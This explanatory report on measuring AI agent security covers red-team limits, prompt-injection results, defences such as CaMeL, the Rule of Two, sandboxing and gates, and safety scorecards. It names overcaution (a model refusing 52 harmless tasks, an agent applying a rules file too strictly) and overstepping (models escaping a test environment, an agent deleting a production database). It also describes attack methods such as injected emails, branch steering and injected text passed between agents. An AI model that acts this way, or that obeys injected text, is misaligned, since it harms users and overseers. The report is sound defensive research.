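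A test of the classifier alone would have shown that it missed an email, but not whether any data could leave. Testers therefore need to follow an attack to its final outcome. EchoLeak is a single demonstrated attack, so it doesn't provide a success rate. Deep and colleagues mention another flaw, ShadowPrompt, from March 2026, which could expose a user's data through Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome if the user visited a malicious web page.

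### The limits of red-team evidence

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the attackers may have run out of time, lacked skill or looked in the wrong place.

Tests often give the attacker a small budget. Bayoumi and colleagues used about four minutes of computing time per harmful request and ran both the chatbot and the attacker on one consumer graphics card. They treat their attack success rates as minimums because a determined attacker could make more than ten attempts.

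Attackers' skill varies just as much. In Gray Swan's competition, a few participants probably had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five attack templates that worked across several scenarios and models with little change, and each of the first four came from a different person. If those four people had not taken part, the same agents might have looked considerably safer.

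Automated red-teaming services also need testing. *GreyZone* (2026) compares four of them on 46 scenarios in realistic agent applications, measuring how many attacks each service finds and how much it costs to run. Google makes a similar point about its own attacks in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, which says that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

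A customer can check for this problem by asking the red team to attack an older version of the agent, or the same agent with its safeguards off. If the red team can't break that version either, its failure to break the protected agent is very weak evidence that the safeguards work.

The scope of a test also limits its conclusions. A red team that tries only prompt injections will not discover that an agent deletes the wrong files by mistake. Most of the tests above give the attacker one message or one document at a time, so they may miss attacks that build up over several steps.

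Results also go out of date quickly. Kurakin and colleagues say that fixed attacks had mostly stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025. They also had trouble comparing their work with earlier adaptive attacks, because most researchers don't release their attacking programs for fear of misuse. The one public program they could reuse broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2 of 80 scenarios, while a version of their own broke it in 6, with 25 attempts at each scenario. A vendor that kept using the older program could report steady progress while newer attackers were improving faster.

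Repeated failure to break an agent is some evidence that it is secure, in proportion to the effort and variety of the attacks. But it can't prove security, for the reasons Herley gave. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in OpenAI's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

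### Do worst-case tests exaggerate everyday risk?

Most emails and web pages contain no attack, and most attackers know less than the people in these tests. Participants in Gray Swan's competition could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not as the frequency of real attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attackers, though adaptive attackers can beat them.

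The objection is right about frequency. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside documents a day, one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and 0.5% of attacks succeed. The agent would encounter an attack about every ten days, and one would succeed about every five and a half years, a rate many companies might accept.

But by the same calculation, a vendor with 10,000 such customers would see about five successful attacks a day. The calculation also doesn't hold if someone targets a particular company. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who had such a prompt, and a scenario close enough to the one it came from, would need about two emails on average, even if the company had gone years without an incident.

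A competition result is an upper bound on real attackers' success only in some respects. The participants had more information than a typical attacker, but a real attacker may have more time, a stronger model or the chance to build up an attack over several messages.

Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that no model is completely immune and that its goal was to make attacks harder and more costly. An adaptive test can measure progress towards that goal by recording how many attempts and how much money and expertise a successful attack required. To estimate everyday losses, a company also needs to know how often attackers try and what each success would cost. It could reasonably use that estimate to set its budget for reviewing false alarms, but should look at the worst case before it lets an agent make irreversible payments.

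## Giving credit for what the agent cannot do

A company that worries about irreversible payments can also remove the agent's payment tool. No email, however well written, can make the agent pay anyone, and the company doesn't have to estimate how often attackers will try. But removing a tool adds nothing to a count of safeguards, and may lower it, because the company no longer needs a detector for suspicious payments.

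### Defences that detect nothing

Rules, text screens and model judges all have to recognise something harmful. The defences below don't.

| Defence | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a permission | The agent can read invoices but has no payment tool | Payments by the agent, whatever the cause |
| Isolation | The agent runs without network access | Leaks over the network |
| Short-lived credentials | A database password expires after an hour | Use of a stolen password the next day |
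| Keeping untrusted text away from decisions | The model that reads emails cannot choose actions | Hidden instructions that add actions |

Suppose one agent has network access and three leak detectors, and another has neither network access nor leak detectors. Counting detectors gives the first agent a score of three and the second a score of zero, although only the first can leak anything over the network. In the accounting firm's coverage matrix, the second agent would get the mark "removed by design".

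Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, measured how well narrow permissions protect an agent. Each agent and each tool ran in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked security proofs. An agent could call a tool only if someone had granted it that permission before the system started. The success rate of prompt injections on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 48% to 7%, with no significant drop in completed tasks.

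In a harsher test, the attacker controlled the agent's code, and the kernel still blocked 73% of attacks. This figure measures the limits more directly, because it doesn't depend on whether a model falls for the attack. The other 27% presumably used tools the agent needed for its work.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example in which an agent finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting.

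1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the chat messages and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
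5. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

If a chat message contains an instruction to forward the whole channel to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards the channel. This holds for any wording or language, and for instructions in emails, web pages and tool results.

But the attacker can still supply false data. A message might claim that Bob has a new address, and the second model might return it. One policy in the paper by Nikolaou and colleagues forbids direct messages when the recipient comes from an untrusted source, which would stop this attack. It would also block the task when there is no attack, since Bob's real address comes from the same channel.

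CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, that someone has correctly marked which tools return trusted data, and that the interpreter has no flaws. It doesn't protect against a planning model that misunderstands the request and writes a harmful program.

Attackers can also exploit choices already in the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's screen in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. These agents' plans often include a step that closes any cookie notice, so an advertisement that imitates one can get the agent to click it. They call this branch steering, and neither of the two extra checks they tried stopped it reliably.

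### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL originally stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later results are more mixed. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested teams in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. Each cell in the table gives the result without CaMeL, then the result with every agent running it.

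| Model | Industrial tasks completed | Office tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 91.1% → 84.4% | 1.5% → 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% | 27.8% → 13.4% | 2.1% → 0.0% |

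There were 112 industrial tasks and 97 office tasks, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Fable 5's office figures leave out 52 harmless tasks that it refused, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. The researchers ran CaMeL without policies, so the table shows the effect of the fixed plan alone.

The fixed set of attacks never worked on GPT-5.5, so CaMeL seems to have a downside and no benefit for this model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might work on it.

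Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email, forwarded by the user's manager, that contains an invoice and several requests. Nobody can plan this in advance because the email determines what needs doing.

Trident therefore lets the planner make limited queries about the email, such as whether it contains an invoice, and caps the amount of information in the answers. Its developers tested it on 45 tasks they wrote for this problem. Under attack, it completed 54% to 74% of them, depending on the model, which was more on average than any other defence they tested.

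Protection reduces performance more for agents that operate a screen, because the plan must anticipate what might appear. Plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, meaning that of 109 tasks an unprotected Claude agent had completed, the protected agent completed 57% in at least one of five attempts. It completed 28% on a single attempt. The 57% figure is realistic only if something can identify the successful attempt.

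CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applications, and the database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to another agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and sent the email. Every attack that still succeeded in the table worked this way. Passing untrusted text separately from instructions reduced successful attacks to zero for all five models, but GPT-4.1 then completed only 24.7% of the office tasks.

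### The Rule of Two: limiting combinations of powers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits what an agent can do within one session. Without supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's private emails. Limiting the assistant to any two of the three stops the attack, and each pair stops it at a different point.

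| Pair | What changes | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | The agent reads emails only from trusted senders | The instruction never reaches the agent |
| A and C | The agent has no access to private data | There is nothing worth stealing |
| A and B | The agent can write only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The data cannot reach the attacker |

The rule prevents attackers from using injected text to steal private data or misuse sensitive systems, provided that the list of trusted senders is sound, the person checking drafts reads them, and nothing harmful passes between sessions. A false note in the agent's memory could carry harm from one session to the next.

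Meta says the rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent with only B and C complies with the rule but could still delete a production database, as the agent at PocketOS did. The rule can also miss risks from teams of agents. One agent may read suppliers' emails, a second the company's records and a third make payments. If they can pass text to each other, the team has all three properties even though no single agent does. Alhindi checks for such combinations before the system starts, using the same list of permissions that the kernel enforces.

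Meta doesn't say how many tasks an agent can no longer complete under the rule, and the number would depend on which property the agent gives up. The closest evidence comes from other systems that enforce limits on agents. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), limits with simulated human approval lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points. But limits don't always reduce useful work. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) found that enforcing policies outside the agent raised the share of tasks completed both safely and usefully by 21.8 points, though part of that gain may be because fewer tasks counted as unsafe.

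### Separating what a gate prevented from what never happened

Many teams write their limits in a file that the agent reads, rather than enforcing them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) tested a 278-word rules file on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. It compared the file with a gate placed in front of a mock service. The gate blocked and logged forbidden requests using a fixed list rather than an AI model. The vendors' permission prompts were off.

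Three of the agents faced situations that might lead them to cross a boundary. Gemini CLI did not take part because the prepaid credit ran out. At the three boundaries involving the mock service, an agent might use a route marked "do not use", take a destructive shortcut, or obey a planted instruction to send its access token somewhere. A fourth boundary involved a planted software package and had no gate.

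| | Behind the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 90 | 45 |
| Runs with a forbidden request | 5 | 7 |
| Runs in which the service accepted the request | 0 | 4 |
| Runs in which the agent crossed the boundary, as the study defined it | 0 | 3 |

No agent crossed a boundary in the 90 gated runs, but the gate was responsible for that in at most five of them, because the other 85 had no forbidden request to block. All five were OpenCode runs, so the gate made no difference to Claude Code or Codex CLI in this test. Blocking a request also doesn't always prevent harm. In three of the seven ungated runs with forbidden requests, the service itself refused them, and in a fourth the agent contacted the planted address but didn't send its token.

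An agent may make no forbidden request only because it never saw the instruction to make one. In six of the gated runs, the gate removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) records separately whether the attack reached the model, whether the agent attempted the harmful action, whether something blocked it and whether the attack achieved its goal. It never counts a timed-out run as prevention.

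Dhuri's study can't show whether the rules file works. Dhuri planned to test agents with and without the file, both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script put the gate in front of all those runs. The ungated runs used a neutral file instead. Behind the gate, agents made forbidden requests in three of 45 runs without the rules file and two of 45 with it, which is no real difference.

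The file may influence behaviour. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, the gate blocked the one attempt to use such a token, and none reached the service. But Codex CLI applied one of the file's rules more strictly than the tasks required, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

### Scoring by the harm still within reach

A team can give these defences credit by assuming that every detector fails and listing the harmful outcomes the agent could still cause. "Detector" here includes anything that has to recognise harm, such as a text screen, a model judge or a person who approves actions. The only defences left are limits that hold whatever the model decides, so a written instruction not to delete files doesn't count.

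Suppose the accounting firm is choosing between two versions of its email agent. The first has nine detectors. It can open all 400 clients' files, write to any address, delete emails and make payments, and its credentials never expire.

The second agent has two detectors. Ordinary software gives it access only to the file of the client whose registered address the email came from, and lets it reply only to that address. It has no tools for deleting emails or making payments, and its credentials expire after each email.

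| Harmful outcome | Severity | Can the firm undo it? | Nine detectors, broad permissions | Two detectors, narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client files reach an outsider | High | No | All 400 clients | One client, if the outsider controls that client's email account |
| Money goes to a stranger | High | Rarely | Up to $20,000 a day | Out of reach |
| The agent deletes emails | Medium | Yes, for 30 days | The whole mailbox | Out of reach |
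| The agent puts false entries in client files | Medium | Yes, from earlier versions | All 400 clients | One client per email |
| A client receives wrong advice | Medium | Partly, with a correction | All 400 clients | One client per email |

The first version has the higher count, nine to two, and may also have the lower miss rate. If 200 malicious emails arrive in a year, a combined miss rate of 1% for the first version's detectors would let two through, and a 10% miss rate for the second version would let through 20. But each email the first version misses could expose every client's files, while each one the second misses could affect at most one client. The firm therefore needs both the miss rate and the list of outcomes.

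The firm should show the irreversible outcomes instead of averaging the table into one score, and should record which tasks the agent can't do because of its narrow permissions. For example, if a client asks the second version to send documents to a bank, an employee has to do it.

The firm should test whether the actions it calls "out of reach" really are. It can switch off the detectors and attempt each action directly through the agent's tools, without waiting for an attack to trick the model. *Bounded Agents* describes such a test, in which the researchers inserted the malicious tool calls themselves. Of 609 attempts, 18 succeeded despite the limits.

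### The case against relying on limits

Narrow permissions take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Asking a person to approve each action is simpler, but users of Claude Code accept 93% of permission prompts, and many set up broad allow rules for convenience. A permission that was narrow at installation may be broad a month later, so the firm should fill in the table from the permissions in use, not the product's defaults.

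A limit can also fail. Alhindi recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the software that fetched packages for them. That software was meant to be their only connection to the outside. A table of reachable outcomes would have marked the outside world as out of reach. Alhindi's design relies on a kernel of about 10,000 lines, small enough to verify, but the proofs cover only certain configurations and assume the hardware works correctly.

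The most persistent problem is harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. In Alhindi's example of an accounts team, one agent approves payments and another makes them, so neither can pay alone. But the first can still approve a false invoice, and no permission check will detect it. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded in *Bounded Agents*, 14 used the same type of action as the user's legitimate task.

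Better limits can reduce this harm. A cap on each payment doesn't stop an agent from making many payments just below it, so Trident's policies can also restrict the number of payments and compare each one with earlier ones. Someone or something still has to judge whether a particular payment within those limits is right, so a model judge is more useful on the payments an agent can still make than on a route the firm has already closed.

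## Reading and writing a safety scorecard

The accounting firm can test its own email agent, but its clients can't, so they have to rely on what other people publish. This is often a scorecard that condenses a lot of evidence into a few grades. Most AI safety scorecards grade companies and their documents, so clients may learn little about a particular agent from a good grade.

### What the scorecards grade

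The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. It gathered public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise.

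The experts could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letter grades are imprecise, as OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has a narrower scorecard that rates companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological attacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score only 51%. The scores are somewhat dated, because they use Anthropic's policy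 of May 2025 and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

A third project, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers only agents. It records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, and 135 of the 240 safety entries were empty. Staufer, Feng and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 agents, and only four agents had a system card of their own.

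| | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Staufer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nine companies | 12 companies' safety frameworks | 30 agents |
| Sources | Public documents, benchmarks, news reports, a survey | The frameworks only | Public information and developers' corrections |
| Items | 37 indicators | 65 criteria | 45 fields per agent |
| Weights | Up to each expert within a domain; domains count equally | Fixed for each criterion; four dimensions count equally | None, as there is no overall score |
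| Evidence about agents | Very little, such as an incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission | Little, as the frameworks mainly concern models | Documents, but no tests |

The lack of evidence about agents matters because most agents run on another company's model. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, use OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't decide what a Breeze agent can change in a customer's database, so a buyer can't judge that risk from OpenAI's grade. HubSpot hired an outside company to test Breeze for security weaknesses, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. They warn that documentation of the model alone may give buyers false assurance.

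### Disclosed policies and tested outcomes

A reader should separate scores for what a company has published from scores for what happened when someone tested its product. In the institute's index, Meta ranks fourth overall, ahead of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, partly because it got better grades for safety frameworks and information sharing. But in Current Harms, the domain closest to tested outcomes, Meta received a D- and the other two each received a C-. Someone who cares mainly about how products behave might rank Meta below the other two.

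Even in that domain, only four of the nine indicators are sets of benchmarks, while others cover subjects such as watermarking and military work. If the experts weighted all nine equally, the benchmarks would make up about 7% of a company's overall grade.

The same distinction applies to the facts in the agent index. Each row of the table pairs something developers disclosed with a result that would show whether it works.

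| Disclosed, out of 30 agents | What a test would measure |
|---|---|
| 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them | How many more actions the agent takes after someone presses stop |
| 9 have a documented sandbox or similar isolation | The share of forbidden actions that the isolation blocks |
| 7 have documented defences against prompt injection | The attack success rate with the defences on and off |
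| 18 have a bug bounty or a channel for reporting flaws | How long the developer takes to fix a reported flaw |

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. That is a good reason to trust that its safeguards exist, but using "8 of 8" to measure protection would be another case of counting mechanisms.

Some scorecards do grade tested outcomes. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The non-profit automatically combined known attack techniques to look for a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one that worked on Grok 4.5 across every domain cost an estimated $58. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding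 one this way would cost more than $14,000.

A price is a useful unit because it includes the attacker's effort. But this price applies to an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and a skilled person might pay much less. The test also covers only people who misuse a model, not attackers who hijack someone else's agent.

Ratings of agents themselves are newer. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is extending its RiskRubric ratings from models to agents and the servers that supply their tools.

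Test results also need scrutiny. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the science of third-party testing and the testers' independence. The Future of Life Institute found that payments from developers limit the independence of some external tests.

### Criticisms, and how the makers answer them

Many of the best criticisms of scorecards come from the people who make them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company could promise to act when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, then set that level too high to matter. It could also break its promise. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

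They answer that a framework is a formal commitment, so its wording matters in its own right. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Vague wording makes a framework harder to enforce, and phrases like "we may consider" lower its score. This is a good defence of rating documents, as long as nobody reads the scores as a measure of how safe the products are.

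A scorecard that relies on disclosure can also underrate a company that does good work privately. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this and says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful because it can't verify them. It left out protection against model theft, for example, because companies rarely publish enough about it. Staufer and colleagues treat missing information more carefully than a single grade allows, writing "none found" if they could find nothing public and "none" only if they could confirm that a safeguard doesn't exist.

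A scorecard's ranking can also depend on its weights. Stelling and colleagues give each of their four dimensions 25%, which puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI scores higher on identifying and analysing risks, and Anthropic on treating and governing them. If identification and analysis counted for 30% each, and treatment and governance for 20% each, OpenAI would lead by half a point. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, so a lead this small shouldn't influence anyone's choice.

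Weights inside a dimension can have odd effects too. According to a table published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), SaferAI then gave 5% of the total score (half of 40% of 25%) to explaining why a framework leaves out certain risks. It gave the same 5% (20% of 25%) to everything to do with searching for unknown risks. A company could therefore gain as much from justifying its omissions as from a thorough plan to find unknown risks.

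SaferAI guards against arbitrary judgments mainly by publishing a quotation and its reasoning for each of its 780 scores, so readers can disagree with a score or apply their own weights. It also discloses that it helped the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 write its framework, which came third. The institute's approach is harder to reproduce because the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential and lets experts choose their own weights. It acknowledges a tension between using experts' judgment and treating every company consistently.

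In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared many models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Many of the safety scores closely tracked capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. The benchmarks in the institute's index may have the same weakness. Such a benchmark can still be useful, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes with files is safer for its user whatever the reason, but the score wouldn't show whether the developer's safety work had achieved anything. Resistance to prompt injection seems less tied to capability, as more capable models in Gray Swan's competition weren't reliably harder to attack.

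Later writers use "safety-washing" more broadly. Staufer and colleagues see a weaker form of it in developers that publish high-level frameworks but only selectively publish the evidence needed to assess risk. Nine of the 30 agents they examined had capability benchmark results, often without any safety evaluation. One of the institute's reviewers applied the term to companies that market their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

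### What scorecards are good for

A scorecard helps buyers who can't test products themselves choose between them. It gathers evidence that would take a buyer weeks to find and presents it in the same order for every company. It also shows what is feasible. Stelling and colleagues point out that once one company has made a commitment, its competitors can hardly claim that it is impractical. Regulators can look for gaps that every company shares, and investors can see which risks a company hasn't addressed.

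The Future of Life Institute (2026) also wants its index to put pressure on companies through their reputations. There is some evidence that this works. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time. Five companies answered again in 2026, though xAI stopped responding. However, answering a survey is much easier than changing a product, and four leading companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

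Two scorecards can disagree without either being wrong. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework makes firmer commitments. The institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead because it also considers research, testing and governance. A buyer should therefore start with the part of a scorecard most relevant to the decision, and ignore the overall grade if that part is missing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the grades don't certify how safely individual models perform in everyday use.

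### Averages and the attacker's choice

Suppose an agent has ten threat vectors, and its safeguards stop 95% of attacks through each of nine and none through the tenth. The average is (9 × 95% + 0%) / 10, or 85.5%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth vector and can use it succeeds every time.

An attacker who doesn't know which vector is open and picks one at random succeeds 14.5% of the time, but an attacker who tries all ten is certain to get in. Keeping the weakness secret therefore helps only if the attacker gives up quickly or someone notices the failed attempts.

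The table uses illustrative figures to compare three ways of combining the same ten results. The severity-weighted score is the average of the vectors' results, each weighted by the harm a successful attack would do.

| Method | Score | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85.5% | The share of attacks stopped if they are spread evenly over the vectors |
| Minimum | 0% | The share stopped if the attacker always uses the weakest vector |
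| Severity-weighted, if the open vector does a tenth as much harm as each of the others | 94.0% | The share of possible harm prevented if attacks are spread evenly |
| Severity-weighted, if the open vector does ten times as much harm as each of the others | 45.0% | The same |

The mean is right for harm that nobody directs, such as an agent's own mistakes, as long as each type of mistake is weighted by how often it happens. The safeguards stop about 94% of mistakes overall if the type they never stop makes up only 1% of mistakes. The mean is also reasonable for a large number of automated attacks that don't adapt to the target.

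The lowest score is the right summary when an attacker can choose the route and every route leads to similar harm. FAR.AI applies this argument to models as a group, because someone refused by one model can try another. A government worried about AI-assisted weapons should therefore look at the least protected model that people can access. A company whose agent runs only on Claude Fable 5 has less reason to worry about Grok, because an attacker can't change which model the agent uses.

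A severity-weighted score is best for deciding how to spend a budget, if the company has realistic estimates of both harm and frequency. But it is still suitable only if attackers don't concentrate on the weakest vector. If attackers can choose where to concentrate, the company should calculate the expected loss per attempt for each vector and look at the largest. Suppose a successful attack costs the company $100 through the open vector and $10,000 through any other. Every attempt through the open vector succeeds, so the average loss is $100 per attempt. Only 5% of attempts through any other vector succeed, but the average loss is $500. An attacker who wants to do the most damage would therefore avoid the open vector, even though it has the lowest score.

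Severity weights are also easy to manipulate, since a vendor can improve its score by declaring that the vector it defends worst leads to only minor harm. Publishing the results for each vector lets customers apply their own weights. If a scorecard has room for only two numbers, they should be the average and the worst result.

This problem affects the institute's own averages less directly, because attackers don't choose between a company's governance and its information sharing. But an average can still hide a failure. Meta got a D+ overall despite an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

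### A protection statement that someone can check

Suppose a vendor advertises an email agent like the accounting firm's as "protected by 174 rules in 10 categories". The statement below could replace the advertisement. All its figures are illustrative.

> These results are for version 3.2 of the email agent, with its default model, settings and permissions. Testing ended on 20 November 2026. An outside team that knew how the safeguards worked and what the agent was allowed to do tried to make it send client data to an address outside the firm. The team could adapt its attacks and make up to 200 attempts per scenario, each consisting of one email. With all safeguards on, the team succeeded in 3 of 30 scenarios with instructions in the text of an email (10%; 95% confidence interval 3% to 26%) and 6 of 30 with instructions in an image (20%; 10% to 37%). With the safeguards off, it succeeded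 in 22 of the same text scenarios and 25 of the same image scenarios. Without an attacker, the agent sent a file to the wrong client in 4 of 200 ordinary tasks (2%; 0.8% to 5%). In 1,000 harmless tasks, the safeguards wrongly blocked 12 (1.2%; 0.7% to 2.1%) and referred another 40 to an employee. By design, the agent has no tools for deleting emails or making payments, and testers who tried both actions directly failed. The vendor has not tested false notes in the agent's memory, malicious plug-in updates or attacks that build up over several emails.

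The scorecard no longer includes the number of rules. If the vendor adds 50 rules, it can repeat the test and report whether the 10% and 20% figures have fallen.

Customers could disprove this statement, unlike the rule count. If another team repeated the test under the same conditions and broke 20 of 30 comparable scenarios with instructions in the text, the vendor's 10% would look far too low.

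The 10% is the share of scenarios that the team broke within 200 attempts. The share of malicious emails that get through would be much lower. The two results under attack are reported separately because an attacker can choose to send an image. A customer worried about a determined attacker should therefore start from the 20% result and its upper limit of 37%, rather than the 15% average. The vendor should also make the result for each scenario available.

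A vendor might object that such a statement shows attackers where to look. Staufer and colleagues considered a similar risk and included only information that was already public in their index. A vendor could publish the results but give the list of untested vectors only to customers. Customers need the list to decide what the agent should have access to, so withholding it from them would be hard to justify.

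Cost is a more serious objection, particularly for a small company. Sixty scenarios with up to 200 attempts each could require 12,000 attempts, and another 12,000 with the safeguards off. A vendor that can't afford this could test one vector with fewer attempts and list the rest as untested. Even "174 rules, not yet tested against an attacker who adapts" would be more useful to a buyer than the original claim.
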